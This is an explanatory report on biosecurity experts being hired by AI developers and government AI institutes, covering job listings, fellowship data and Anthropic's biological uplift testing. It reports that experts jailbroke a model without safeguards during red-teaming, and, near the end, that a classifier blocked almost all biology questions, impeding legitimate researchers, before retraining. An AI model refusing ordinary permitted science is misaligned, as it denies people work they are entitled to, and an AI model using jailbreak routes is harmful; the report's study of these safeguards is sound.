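# Biosecurity professionals moving into AI companies and government AI institutes

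## The biosecurity workforce and the AI jobs that recruit from it

Biosecurity is work to prevent, detect and withstand the deliberate or accidental release of dangerous pathogens and toxins. It overlaps with health security, the wider public-health work of preparing for and responding to epidemics of any origin, and many people do both during their careers. Since 2023, AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind among them), have hired virologists and former biodefence officials to find out whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and to build measures against it. Government AI institutes, the state bodies that test advanced models, have also recruited from the field. These moves may have built expertise that both fields can use, or they may have left biosecurity with fewer experienced people.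 The evidence consists of documented cases and hardly any statistics.

### Who does biosecurity work

Before 2001, American biodefence activities were mainly within the Department of Defense, according to Berger's *Biodefense Workforce*. Strictly, biodefence means defence against a biological attack, while biosecurity also includes public-health measures, but Berger notes that the distinction has since blurred.

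Biosecurity professionals now work for several kinds of employer. Governments have biodefence offices in their defence, foreign and health ministries. Beth Cameron, a member of the committee for the National Academies' *Strengthening Preparedness Against Novel Biological Threat Agents Enabled Through Artificial Intelligence*, twice helped to establish and lead the White House directorate for global health security and biodefence, and held senior posts at the State and Defense departments. She is now a professor at Brown University's Pandemic Center, one of a handful of university centres that study biosecurity, along with the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. Nonprofits such as NTI, where Cameron helped to set up a biological programme, do policy and technical work that neither governments nor universities have taken on. Public-health agencies detect and respond to outbreaks.

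DNA-synthesis firms make genetic material to order and mail it to laboratories, so somebody has to check what customers are ordering. According to *Opportunities to Strengthen U.S. Biosecurity from AI-Enabled Bioterrorism*, a report from the Washington think tank CSIS, the US list of regulated agents and toxins has 63 entries, and adding export-controlled items for foreign orders brings the total to about 150. CSIS expects such lists to miss harmful sequences that future AI tools design from scratch, so firms would need more biological judgement than they use today.

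There appears to be no published census of the biosecurity workforce, nor a count of those who have left it for AI. The workforce is hard to count partly because no licence or job title defines it, and a university virologist may spend only one month a year on the subject. Figures can also mislead because "biosecurity" has more than one meaning. The Australian National Audit Office's *Delivery of the Biosecurity Workforce* (2025) concerns staff of the agriculture department, whose biosecurity work consists largely of keeping foreign pests and diseases out of the country. American planning documents discuss training and funding the workforce. NIH (2024), the US medical-research agency, hosts a federal plan that recommends stronger "workforce proficiencies" in managing biological risk, and the Center for Health Security (2023) made the case for investing in biosafety staff, who work to prevent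 laboratory accidents. Campaigners for the field describe a shortage of people, which an Effective Altruism Forum post, *If you're agentic, work in biosecurity*, names as the primary constraint. That may be right, but it is hard to say what any number of departures would mean without knowing the size of the field, since losing forty people would matter far more to a field of four hundred than to one of ten thousand.

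### Why AI developers came to need biologists

The demand for biosecurity professionals comes from a type of company policy that began to appear in 2023. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy that September, and OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published its first Preparedness Framework in December. In both, the company named dangerous capabilities, including biological ones, committed to testing each new model for them, and promised stronger protections if a model reached a threshold. According to Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025), every safety framework that a leading developer had released by July 2025 made some reference to biological risk.

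Anthropic concedes that this focus on biology is a little odd, since the models are general-purpose and could be misused in many other ways. It argues that a virus can spread far beyond its first target, and that cheap DNA synthesis and standard laboratory kits have already lowered the material barriers, so know-how is now a more important obstacle. CSIS supports this with historical examples. The American bioweapons programme of the Second World War employed around 4,500 people. Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that tried to use anthrax and botulinum in the 1990s, had fewer than two dozen technical members. In 2017 two Canadian scientists rebuilt horsepox, an extinct relative of smallpox, for about $100,000, with much of the DNA arriving by post. The examples are only loosely comparable, since Aum's biological attacks failed and the Canadians were skilled scientists working on vaccines and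 cancer treatments, but each required someone with training, and the fear is that a model might substitute for that training.

Testing for that means measuring uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI model over existing tools. In trials at Anthropic, participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet plus a version of Claude without its safeguards. Biodefence experts then marked the plans against a detailed rubric. CSIS reports that, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the company had set 80 per cent as the score at which a model would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse; one employee scored 91 per cent with the model's help, but the average stayed below that threshold. Participants using the next generation of Claude scored much higher than the internet-only group. Anthropic decided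 that it could no longer confidently rule out uplift to people with basic scientific training, and released Claude Opus 4 with stricter protections as a precaution. According to CSIS, OpenAI also took a precaution in July 2025 by treating its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology.

Much therefore depends on the mark a biologist gives an essay. Someone has to decide which steps towards a weapon are hard, write a test that captures them, and define a competent answer. A general software engineer cannot do this, and a general biologist may not be able to either. Anthropic warned in *Frontier threats red teaming for AI safety*, its 2023 account of an early biological test project, that the work "requires intensive investments of time and subject matter expertise".

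AI developers still need biosecurity professionals after testing a model. Once a developer decides that a model may give uplift, it needs safeguards to stop or detect misuse: training the model to refuse dangerous requests, classifiers (programs that scan questions and answers and block some of them), investigation of suspicious accounts, and special access for vetted users. Each requires someone who can distinguish a vaccine researcher's question from a would-be attacker's.

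### The kinds of job

Job advertisements are the best public evidence of what the new jobs involve, though they describe the person an employer hopes to find rather than the work people actually do.

A red team probes a model for dangerous abilities or weak safeguards before others find them. In 2025, Anthropic advertised for a *Research Scientist, Frontier Red Team (CBRN, Biosecurity)*. CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, and is the usual label for weapons-related teams and risk categories. Anthropic said the scientist might spend a day retraining a model to see how well it could do on a test the scientist had designed, working through a threat with a national-security expert, or briefing officials. It wanted an advanced degree in biology or substantial research experience, plus the ability to write clean Python code, and offered $315,000 to $340,000 a year. OpenAI's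 *Biosafety Red Teaming Specialist* is more senior and managerial. The specialist shapes the test scenarios, checks the quality of other people's findings and runs the "bio bounty", a programme that rewards outside researchers for exposing weaknesses in the company's biological safeguards. OpenAI asked for at least eight years of technical CBRN experience, so almost all eligible candidates would already have had a career elsewhere.

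A threat modeller works out who might misuse a model, how they would do it, and at which point the model would make a difference. At OpenAI, the *Threat Modeler, Preparedness* works on the team that measures severe risks from the company's models. Regular work includes checking with evaluators that the tests match the scenarios, and estimating with the biology lead how much risk remains after the safeguards. The job also covers cyberattacks and loss of control over AI systems. OpenAI did not list a biology degree as a requirement, so for this job it competes for biodefence analysts more than for laboratory scientists.

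The safeguards scientist builds the protections, and this job overlaps most with the older biosecurity field. In 2025 Anthropic's *Research/Engineer Scientist, CBRN (Bio/Chem)* sought people who had handled coronaviruses or other high-consequence pathogens, knew high-containment laboratories or the federal rules on dangerous agents, and had worked with government biodefence programmes. They would train classifiers, build tests and contribute to risk assessments that "directly inform" decisions on releasing models. Anthropic acknowledged that few people combine advanced biology with machine learning, and told applicants not to rule themselves out for lacking part of it. It has since added a management role, *Research Manager, Biological Safety*, in which the main problem is blocking sophisticated attackers without obstructing the far larger number of legitimate life scientists. The company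 was still advertising for biologists in July 2026, with its *Safeguards Biological Safety Research Scientist* (2026).

A misuse investigator deals with real users. Anthropic's *Technical CBRN-E Threat Investigator* (the E is for explosives) searches large datasets for attempts to develop weapons, writes intelligence reports and passes cases to enforcement staff. The job resembles an intelligence analyst's, with a biological speciality. A copy of the listing gives the pay as $230,000 to $290,000.

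Government evaluators test models that they did not build. The UK AI Security Institute's *Research Scientist (Virologist), Chem-Bio* closed to applicants on 6 September 2026. The Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Scientist, Virologist, Chem-Bio* describes the work as leading research on how AI systems perform at virology tasks and turning the findings into evidence for decision-makers. The biologist in the American counterpart, CAISI's *Biologist Lead Large Language Model Chemical Biological Security Evaluations*, also coordinates methods and findings with other federal agencies. A second CAISI post, for an evaluator of specialised biological models, called for a research record in building or testing such models.

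The policy lead's role is the hardest to define. In companies, policy leads help decide which biological questions a model should answer, and in government they report results to ministers and other departments. The UK AI Security Institute listed its *Workstream Lead, Chem-Bio* as a policy job paying £74,605 to £125,000, well below the Californian salaries.

### The government institutes and their names

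Both of the main government institutes have changed their names, which can make someone who stayed at one institute appear to have changed employers. The UK's AI Safety Institute began at the Bletchley Park summit of 2023 and became the AI Security Institute (AISI) in February 2025. A job listing from before the change describes a chemical and biological team that studied whether models could troubleshoot laboratory work or design modified biological agents. A later listing, *Research Scientist/Engineer, Biological and Chemical Models*, put AI-assisted chemical and biological weapons first among the institute's security concerns.

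The US institute has had three names. The Biden administration founded it as the AI Safety Institute, within the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). In 2025 the Trump administration renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (FedScoop, *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members*). In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence" (Tom's Hardware, *Trump tells federal agencies to use the term 'Super Intelligence'*), and the institute is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). The listings and company partnerships of 2025 and most of 2026 use the name CAISI.

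Government AI institutes on both sides of the Atlantic have dropped "safety" from their names but still work on biology. FedScoop reports that one of the six task groups in NIST's renamed industry consortium is for chemical and biological security. CAISI searched for a lead biologist using a fast-track hiring power reserved for occupations in which NIST has a severe shortage of candidates. But by 30 September 2026, CAISSI's careers page listed its Chem/Bio team, like all its other teams, as not hiring.

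### What counts as a move, and what counts as a loss

People often speak of biosecurity experts "going into AI" as if this were one thing. It covers at least four.

A career move means leaving one employer for another. Stephanie Guerra, another member of the National Academies committee, worked on biodefence policy at the White House science office, became head of strategic partnerships at CAISI, and now leads research on AI and biology at RAND, a nonprofit research organisation. People on secondment or in advisory roles stay with their employer, which lends them out for a time or shares a few of their days. Cameron sits on NTI's forum on AI and biology while remaining a professor at Brown. Contract work is a smaller commitment still, and an outside specialist who enters OpenAI's bio bounty or reviews a set of test questions may do it in the evenings.

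The remaining form is a change of subject within the same employer, either from biosecurity to AI or the reverse. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft trained in machine learning for protein engineering. According to the National Academies, he has most recently led research on how AI-designed proteins can evade DNA-synthesis screening and how to improve screening to catch them. He may see this as one continuous line of work, but if it was a change of subject, biosecurity gained a specialist from AI without a change of employer.

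People worry that the new AI jobs will cause thinning, meaning that biosecurity work outside AI has fewer experienced people than it would have had without those jobs. Thinning is hard to measure because nobody can observe what would otherwise have happened. Suppose a university centre has ten experienced analysts and one leaves for an AI company. If the grant behind her post was about to end and she would have gone into pharmaceuticals, the AI job caused no thinning. The effect also depends on backfill, which means filling the post that a departing specialist leaves. If the centre hires a new graduate, it has ten analysts again but less experience. If it hires a veteran from a health ministry, it replaces the lost experience, but the ministry is now short an experienced person. Thinning could also be negative if AI money drew newcomers into biology who later took up biosecurity work outside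 AI.

A list of departures therefore settles very little, and each case needs five questions:

1. Who moved, and from where?
2. What task did they take up?
3. What did they make that others can use?
4. Did anyone refill their old post?
5. Did they, or their knowledge, come back?

An official biography usually answers the first two questions, at least partly. According to Samantha Arnett's biography on the National Academies page, she investigates CBRN misuse at OpenAI and previously held senior roles at the State Department, US Special Operations Command and the National Security Council staff. The page gives no dates, so it is unclear which post she left. Published tests and papers help answer the third question. The fourth bears most directly on thinning but is the least documented, because employers announce arrivals and seldom mention unfilled posts. Most of these moves are no more than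 three years old, so some of the people who will return have not had time to do so.

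## What the classes of one biosecurity fellowship show

The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security publishes the name and employer of every fellow it admits to its training programme, the Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity fellowship (ELBI). This is one of the few public lists of people in biosecurity, and it provides a small, rather odd sample of a field that nobody seems to have counted.

### How the fellowship works and who pays for it

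The fellowship is part-time and lasts ten months. According to the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity Fellowship*, fellows attend a workshop near Washington, another abroad, and a symposium with former fellows. The Center pays for their travel, meals and lodging. Fellows don't have to relocate and can fit the program around a job or a degree, so joining is not in itself a career move.

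Applicants need a master's or doctoral degree, a place on a doctoral programme, or three years' work in a related field such as public health, biotechnology or national security. The Center's *Apply to the ELBI Fellowship* also requires a personal statement, an essay on a current problem in biosecurity, a CV, two letters of recommendation and a short video. Reviewers judge the quality of these but also try to vary each class by country, technical background and experience. A class is therefore not a representative sample of the applicants, let alone of the field. For example, reviewers who already have several policy analysts from Washington may prefer an epidemiologist from Lagos to another analyst. Applications for 2027 closed on 30 September 2026, and the Center expects to announce that class by the end of December.

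The Defense Department paid for the fellowship's first five years. The UPMC Center for Health Security (2016), as the Center was called before it moved to Johns Hopkins, credited the department's Defense Threat Reduction Agency with supporting the launch in 2012. When the department seemed unlikely to renew its funding, Open Philanthropy, a large American grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, recommended a grant of $2,744,000 for three years. With about 28 fellows a year, that comes to roughly $33,000 per fellow, although part of the money was for alumni events.

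Open Philanthropy's *Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security* says the funder expected the "small talent pool of subject matter experts" to limit how fast the field could grow. It hoped the fellowship would give young scientists a way in, connect specialists who seldom met and, in the longer term, help better-qualified people into senior biosecurity posts in the US government. For that last aim, a fellow who leaves a federal biodefence office for an AI company is at least a partial loss, however useful her new work may be.

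Open Philanthropy has remained the main funder. It appears as a supporter in every class announcement from 2022 to 2026, alongside another grantmaker, Effective Giving, in 2024. It has also given the Center much larger sums. A 2019 grant of $19.5 million over three years, recorded in Good Ventures' *CHS*, covered the Center's research and advocacy as well as the fellowship. Open Philanthropy lists another $10 million over three years from 2023. It also has a separate programme on the risks of advanced AI, so biologists in the fellowship's network are likely to hear about AI work.

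### Applicants and places

The applicant numbers come from the Center's yearly announcements, published in 2022 (*Center for Health Security announces fellows accepted to Emerging Leaders in Biosecurity*), January 2023, December 2023, January 2025 and December 2025.

| Class | Applicants | Fellows | Applicants per place |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 228 | 30 | 7.6 |
| 2023 | more than 227 | 31 | at least 7.3 |
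| 2024 | about 350 | 30 | about 11.7 |
| 2025 | more than 300 | 31 | at least 9.7 |
| 2026 | more than 270 | 25 | at least 10.8 |

Competition was stiffer in the last three classes than in the first two, but it did not rise steadily. The 2024 applicant pool was the largest in the programme's history. Reported applications fell for 2026 from the year before, but the ratio of applicants to fellows rose again because the Center admitted six fewer people. If AI jobs were drawing away ambitious newcomers, applications might fall, and the figures show no collapse. However, the fellowship takes little time and is open to people from nearly every country, so growth in one group of applicants could easily hide a fall in another. A high ratio also doesn't necessarily mean a large supply of biosecurity workers, because people who want a free fellowship may not want, or be ready for, a full-time job.

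### Where the fellows worked

The five lists contain 147 fellows, none of whom worked for an AI developer when the Center admitted them. Jake Pencharz, in the class of 2025, was the only one who worked for a government AI institute, then called the UK AI Safety Institute.

A wider category covers organisations that work on AI, whether or not they also work on biology. It includes a research institute, think tank or nonprofit if the risks, governance or testing of advanced AI is one of its main lines of work. It excludes whole universities and commercial firms because almost any large one does something with AI. The government column includes legislatures, European Union bodies, public-health departments and state laboratories, but not international organisations such as the World Health Organization. A fellow with two listed employers goes in the leftmost column that fits.

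| Class | AI developer | Government AI institute | Other organisation working on AI | Other government body | Everyone else |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 10 | 18 |
| 2023 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 | 22 |
| 2024 | 0 | 0 | 4 | 7 | 19 |
| 2025 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 10 | 16 |
| 2026 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 9 | 11 |
| Total | 0 | 1 | 15 | 45 | 86 |

Both fellows in the AI column for 2022 came from the Future of Humanity Institute, a now-closed Oxford research centre that studied threats to human survival. For 2024, the column lists fellows from RAND; SecureBio, which writes biological tests for AI models; the careers nonprofit 80,000 Hours; and The Future Society, which works on AI governance. For 2025, it again lists fellows from RAND and SecureBio, along with fellows from two policy organisations, the Centre for Long-Term Resilience and the Institute for Progress. The five fellows for 2026 include Luca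 Righetti of GovAI, a research centre on AI governance, and Jasper Götting of SecureBio.

RAND studies many subjects, but its three fellows count because it has a substantial programme on AI and biology. Chatham House, CSIS and the Council on Strategic Risks also publish on AI among many other subjects, but the rule excludes them. Removing RAND would cut the total from 15 to 12, and adding the other three organisations would raise it to 21. Under the current rule, the share goes from 7 per cent in 2022 to 20 per cent in 2026, with one class at zero in between. Under a looser rule that includes those three organisations, it goes from 10 to 24 per cent, with a dip in 2025. The last class has a higher share than the first under both rules, but the difference is three people.

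Even a real rise would not show that biologists were leaving for AI. The rule codes fellows by employer, not by the work they do, and a fellow at RAND may work on pandemic planning. Some organisations also began working on AI while their staff kept the same employer. The overlap between biosecurity and AI is older than the new jobs. The Future of Humanity Institute had a fellow in 2019 and another in 2021, before Anthropic and OpenAI published their safety policies in 2023. Researchers there already treated engineered pandemics and advanced AI as related subjects.

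The absence of fellows from AI developers is less striking than it looks. The Center chose its 2022 and 2023 classes before those policies existed, and it announced the 2024 class in the month that OpenAI published its first Preparedness Framework. Only the last two classes, with 56 fellows in total, were chosen when AI developers had many biosecurity jobs to offer. People who already hold such a job have less reason to apply to a fellowship that asks about their "interest in exploring a career in biosecurity". The lists can show who came to the fellowship from AI, but the worry about thinning concerns people who move to AI after the fellowship, perhaps several years later.

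Stephanie Guerra appears in the 2023 list under the White House science office, so the table counts her as an ordinary government employee. She later worked at CAISI and then RAND, which fall under AI institutes and other AI organisations respectively, but the 2023 row shows zero for both categories.

### Where some of the 2022 fellows went

The class of 2022 is a reasonable place to start looking for departures, since its members joined the fellowship before the new AI jobs appeared and have had four years to take one. Institutional pages list later posts for five of the 30 fellows, and a sixth, Jonas Sandbrink, went from the Future of Humanity Institute to the UK AI Security Institute. Searches for three more found no such page, and the follow-up has not covered the other 21. The six cannot be taken to represent the class, so a percentage based on them would not mean much.

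Two of the six are at universities, two work for the same biosecurity nonprofit, one is at a grantmaker and one went to a government AI institute. None is known to have joined an AI developer, but this is partly because of the search method. Universities and nonprofits publish staff biographies and AI companies mostly do not, so searching institutional pages finds people who stayed in biosecurity more easily than those who left for a company.

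Janvi Ahuja made the clearest move from biosecurity to AI. In 2022 she was at the Future of Humanity Institute. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Janvi Ahuja* describes her doctoral research as statistical modelling of infectious diseases and dangerous pathogens. During a winter fellowship at GovAI she studied the security implications of advanced AI, including its CBRN uses, and the difficulty of controlling AI agents. She also worked on forecasting methods at Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. According to Coefficient Giving's *Janvi Ahuja*, she has finished her doctorate and is now a senior program associate on its Navigating Transformative AI team. Coefficient Giving also funded her biosecurity fellowship.

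Ahuja's move is hard to count as a loss of experienced labour, because she was a doctoral student and left no biosecurity post to refill. She might have gone into AI even without the new jobs at AI developers. Biosecurity did lose a possible future specialist in disease modelling, but nobody can say how likely she was to become one.

Tessa Alexanian stayed in biosecurity but also works with people from AI. She came to the fellowship from a job as a safety and security officer at the iGEM Foundation, which runs a student competition in synthetic biology. She now leads technical work on the Common Mechanism, an open-source baseline for checking orders of synthetic DNA, at the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS). MATS's *Tessa Alexanian* also lists her as a mentor in IBBIS's stream at MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. If trainees in that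 stream take up DNA screening, the AI field will be adding people to the biosecurity workforce rather than drawing them away.

The other three have remained close to their earlier work:

- Mayra Ameneiros, formerly at King's College London, is a senior fellow at IBBIS. CRDF Global's *Affiliated Expert, Biosecurity* credits her with more than 16 years' experience and a seat on a World Health Organization advisory group whose subjects include deliberate outbreaks.
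- Anna Bezruki was at Georgetown University in 2022 and is a doctoral candidate there, according to the Geneva Graduate Institute's *Anna Bezruki*. She studies how international bodies govern outbreaks.
- Jassi Pannu, a physician, left Stanford after a decade and joined the fellowship's own host in 2025, as the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Jassi Pannu, MD* reports. She is a senior scholar there and an assistant professor at the university's school of public health.

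Unlike the people in the AI cases, Pannu, a Stanford physician with an interest in biosecurity, went to a biosecurity centre. Stanford may or may not have replaced her. People in the field changed employers and left gaps long before AI developers began to hire. Separating the effect of the AI jobs from this ordinary turnover would require records of departures from both before and after 2023.

The fellowship could supply part of such a record. The Center's page names 263 people in nine classes from 2017 to 2026 (it lists no class of 2020), and someone could look up most of them in a few weeks. The older classes would be the most informative, because the AI jobs often require long experience and many of the 2022 fellows were students or junior staff. Someone who was a promising federal analyst in 2017 is now about the right age to be recruited, and would be hard for a biodefence office to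 replace. Even a complete follow-up would probably overstate the pull of AI on the field as a whole, because fellows are unusually ambitious and well connected, and their main funder is interested in both AI and biosecurity.

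## Anthropic: turning biological expertise into tests and safeguards

Anthropic's early work on biological risk relied on outside experts. In the six months before July 2023, Anthropic spent more than 150 hours with unnamed "top biosecurity experts" to find out what its model could tell someone who wanted a biological weapon. That is about four weeks of full-time work for one person.

The experts and the company's staff first agreed on what information would be dangerous. The experts then worked with the model through a secure interface, without the public product's monitoring and enforcement tools, and learned to jailbreak it (get past its refusals). They found that it could sometimes give sophisticated, accurate, expert-level answers. Such answers were rare in most but not all of the areas they studied, and larger models did better. Anthropic concluded that a model without safeguards could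 help an attacker work faster than with the internet alone and do some things they otherwise couldn't. It thought both effects were probably small at the time but might become a real danger within two or three years.

That forecast has held up fairly well, though only by the measurements of Anthropic, which also made the forecast. After its precautionary decision on Claude Opus 4 in 2025, the company judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could "significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors".

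The project also led Anthropic to start building a permanent team instead of relying on occasional help. Anthropic finished the project with more experiments to run than it had at the start, and it wanted to turn the experts' knowledge into automated tests that it could repeat on every new generation of models. In 2023 it asked for "technical researchers" who could prototype quickly, so it seems to have wanted to hire engineers and consult outside biologists when needed. By early 2025 it was advertising for biologists too.

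### The backgrounds Anthropic looked for

Two Anthropic teams advertised for biologists in 2025, and they wanted rather different people. The Frontier Red Team was interested in biologists worried about AI, but also in machine-learning researchers who had built protein models and people who had managed large testing projects. Candidates did not need a career in biosecurity. Part of the job would be to read the biosecurity literature and work out at what level an AI capability should cause concern.

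The Safeguards team wanted people with backgrounds closer to traditional biosecurity. Besides the laboratory and government experience described above, Anthropic asked for familiarity with the Biological Weapons Convention, the treaty that bans such weapons, and with the oversight of dual-use research, which can be used for good or harm. The new scientist would also build tools that let biodefence experts write their own tests. The team ran some of its uplift testing with government laboratories and private firms, so part of the job was to connect outside specialists with the company's engineers.

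A Safeguards vacancy is therefore more likely than a Frontier Red Team vacancy to go to someone from a high-containment laboratory or a biodefence office. The same is true of the post of *Policy Manager, Chemical Weapons and High Yield Explosives*, which Anthropic advertised in January 2026 (Konrad, 2026, *Why Are Two Of The Biggest AI Startups Hiring Chemical Weapons Experts?*). According to a copy of the listing, the duties include writing threat models and designing tests of models' knowledge of these weapons. Anthropic required a doctorate in chemistry or a related field and at least five to eight years' experience in defence against chemical weapons or explosives. Few people outside governments and their contractors are likely to meet these requirements. Anthropic advertised the post again on 28 April, perhaps because it had struggled to fill it or wanted a second person.

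Anthropic has since recruited for roles further from biology. In August 2026 it advertised for a *Policy Design Manager, Conventional Weapons* (2026). It also sought a threat-intelligence manager for CBRN, explosives and "advanced weapons", which Effective Altruism's *Opportunities Board* listed under both AI safety and biosecurity. A count of biosecurity vacancies based on that board would include this job, although much of the work has nothing to do with pathogens.

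Anthropic has said much more about these posts than about the people who filled them. Neither its account of the 2023 project nor its 2025 reports on biological testing name the biologists who took part. The biology leaders it has named work on products. Anthropic's *Claude for Life Sciences* names Jonah Cool, who leads partnerships, and Eric Kauderer-Abrams, who leads research and development. Kauderer-Abrams had joined a couple of months before the product's October launch, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). In September 2026 he confirmed that the company had its own wet lab, a laboratory for physical experiments (The Korea Times, *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, 2026). A spokesperson said the lab was not specifically for drug discovery and declined to elaborate, so it is unclear whether any safety testing happens there.

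A biologist who joins Anthropic may have no connection with biosecurity, before or after the move. For biologists who do have one, the public record does not name their former employers, so nobody can trace who filled the jobs they left.

### From a biologist's judgement to a release decision

Biologists first use their judgement to build a threat model. In the 2023 project, this meant deciding which information was dangerous, how an attacker would have to combine it, and how accurate and frequent the model's good answers had to be to pose a threat. An attacker usually needs many correct pieces that fit together, so a single alarming answer may matter little, and a test based on the threat model has to examine a whole plan.

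In Anthropic's planning trials, experts marked the plans, and the company also counted "critical failures", mistakes that would make a plan fail in the real world. The two measures can lead to different conclusions. Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025) reports that novices with Claude 3.7 Sonnet did somewhat better than those without a model, but even the best plan from a participant with the model contained critical mistakes. Some experts who probed the model directly saw better knowledge of certain aspects of weapons work, while others thought it made too many serious errors to carry an attack through.

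Somebody must then choose a pass mark, such as the 80 per cent that Anthropic used for that model. This is probably the least reliable step, because there is no record of biological attacks planned with a chatbot to check the mark against. The mark depends on what experienced people think an attacker would need.

In 2024 Anthropic gave eight people basic biology protocols to carry out, some with Claude and some with only the internet. Claude made no detectable difference, but everyone did surprisingly well. Experts have often assumed that a novice would fail in the laboratory for lack of tacit knowledge, the practical skill that is hard to put into writing. Anthropic took the result as a hint that this obstacle may be smaller than many believed, though the trial was small and the tasks were simple. The company then co-sponsored a larger study with Sentinel Bio, a pandemic-prevention nonprofit,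 through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

Anthropic also uses biologists' judgement to build its classifiers. It writes a set of rules, called a constitution, on what a classifier should block and what it should allow. Staff produce training examples from those rules, train the classifier on them and check the result. Deciding what to block is difficult. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists who make a live vaccine have to grow the pathogen it protects against. A rule against helping anyone grow a dangerous virus would also block these scientists, but if the rule made an exception for vaccines, an attacker could claim to be making one.

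Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons in its release decisions. A model reaches CB-1 if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new weapons. In June 2026 the company placed Mythos 5 above the first threshold and below the second, but said this judgement was much less clear than for earlier models. In September it reached the same conclusion about Mythos 5.1, "with some uncertainty". It released the model's general version, Claude Fable 5.1, with biological safeguards and restricted Mythos 5.1 itself to vetted users.

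### Who did the testing

The division of labour is clearest for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Anthropic's staff ran the planning trials, and the participants were Anthropic employees and people supplied by Sepal AI, an outside firm. Biodefence experts probed the model, SecureBio had written the virology test, and the American and British government institutes tested the model before its release. Anthropic drew on the institutes' results but made the final decision itself.

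The Sepal participants and the employees cannot be treated as one larger trial. Some of the Sepal participants used a version of Claude that was less likely to refuse harmful requests, while the employees used a different preview or an older model. Employees of an AI company may also be better than an ordinary novice at getting useful answers from Claude.

The decision on Mythos 5.1 depended even more on individual experts. The question was whether the model could replace an outstanding specialist, and one way to test that is to have specialists work with it and rate it. According to *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1*, a commentary on the system card (the company's published account of its tests), most of the specialists thought the model could do most steps but left narrow gaps. Only some rated it as a knowledgeable specialist, and none rated it as a world-leading expert.

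*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment from September 2026, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2 but finds the evidence thin. The reviewers thought that fewer than ten experts might have taken part, with only three giving feedback on chemical weapons. They also questioned an automated test in which people and the model designed RNA sequences. People had two to three hours, and the model had one million tokens (the units of text it processes), worth about $50. The reviewers estimated that people had two to ten times the model's resources, so the test may have understated what the model can do. Anthropic had let third parties examine a near-final version for other risks, such as autonomous behaviour, but disclosed no such assessment for chemical and biological risks.

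For the earlier Mythos Preview, *Section 2*, a third-party summary of that model's card, reports at least 12 expert red-teamers. Their median rating was two out of four, which describes a model that saves an expert meaningful time without consistently offering new insights. The reviewers' figure for Mythos 5.1 is a guess, so the number of experts may not have fallen. Even a dozen is a small group for such a decision, and one or two people with unusual views could shift the result. If experienced people in the field are scarce, hiring some of them does not solve the problem, because the company still needs outside experts to check their work.

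### What people outside the company can use

Anthropic has published its general method for red-teaming, the results of its planning trials, the laboratory pilot and an explanation of how its classifiers work. It withheld the detailed findings of the 2023 project as highly sensitive, but briefed governments and other AI developers on them. It also warned that tests based on expert knowledge were likely to contain sensitive information, which limits them to trusted partners. There are good reasons for this caution, since a precise account of where a model helps an attacker would itself help an attacker. But as a result, most of the published material consists of conclusions about Claude. A health ministry might learn something from the finding that novices coped well in a laboratory, but a DNA-synthesis firm would probably find little it could use.

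Anthropic privately shared with the National Nuclear Security Administration, part of the US Department of Energy, what it had learned about identifying and reducing risks in other CBRN fields. The agency adapted these lessons to test Claude for nuclear and radiological knowledge. This is a documented case of a government body reusing the company's methods, although the people who benefited were nuclear specialists.

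*Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes five cases from the company's September 2026 threat report. In each case, which occurred between late 2025 and mid-2026, researchers sought help with potentially dangerous biology. One of them had ties to a military research institute. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said that people seldom ask outright for a weapon, and that the danger comes from small pieces of specialised help. Anthropic shared its findings with governments, AI safety organisations and industry partners, but did not publicly name the scientists or their institutions because exposure might harm legitimate research. The report met some scepticism, according to The Korea Times. An outside virologist would find it hard to judge whether that scepticism is justified without knowing who the scientists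 were.

### The complaint about blocked biology

One safeguard that came from this expertise blocked almost all biology questions when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026. A less capable Claude model answered them instead. pharmaphorum's *Anthropic puts life sciences at heart of new AI model* reported a swift backlash from AI researchers over this rerouting, which also affected chemistry and cybersecurity. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, called the range of blocked biology questions "sometimes comically" broad, though he considered the model the best available. Anthropic planned to give vetted users wider access to the less restricted Mythos 5 but had no clear timeline, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026).

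Anthropic promised in its launch announcement, *Claude Fable 5 Mythos 5*, to reduce false positives, harmless requests that its safeguards block by mistake. Two months later it worked with internal and external experts to rewrite the classifier's rules, spelled out harmless uses in detail and retrained the classifier. Anthropic said this cut biology-related fallbacks, switches to a weaker model, by about 85 per cent in its tests. Questions about symptoms, laboratory results and school biology would now mostly get through, and doctors would get more help with clinical work. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* described the change as a careful bet.

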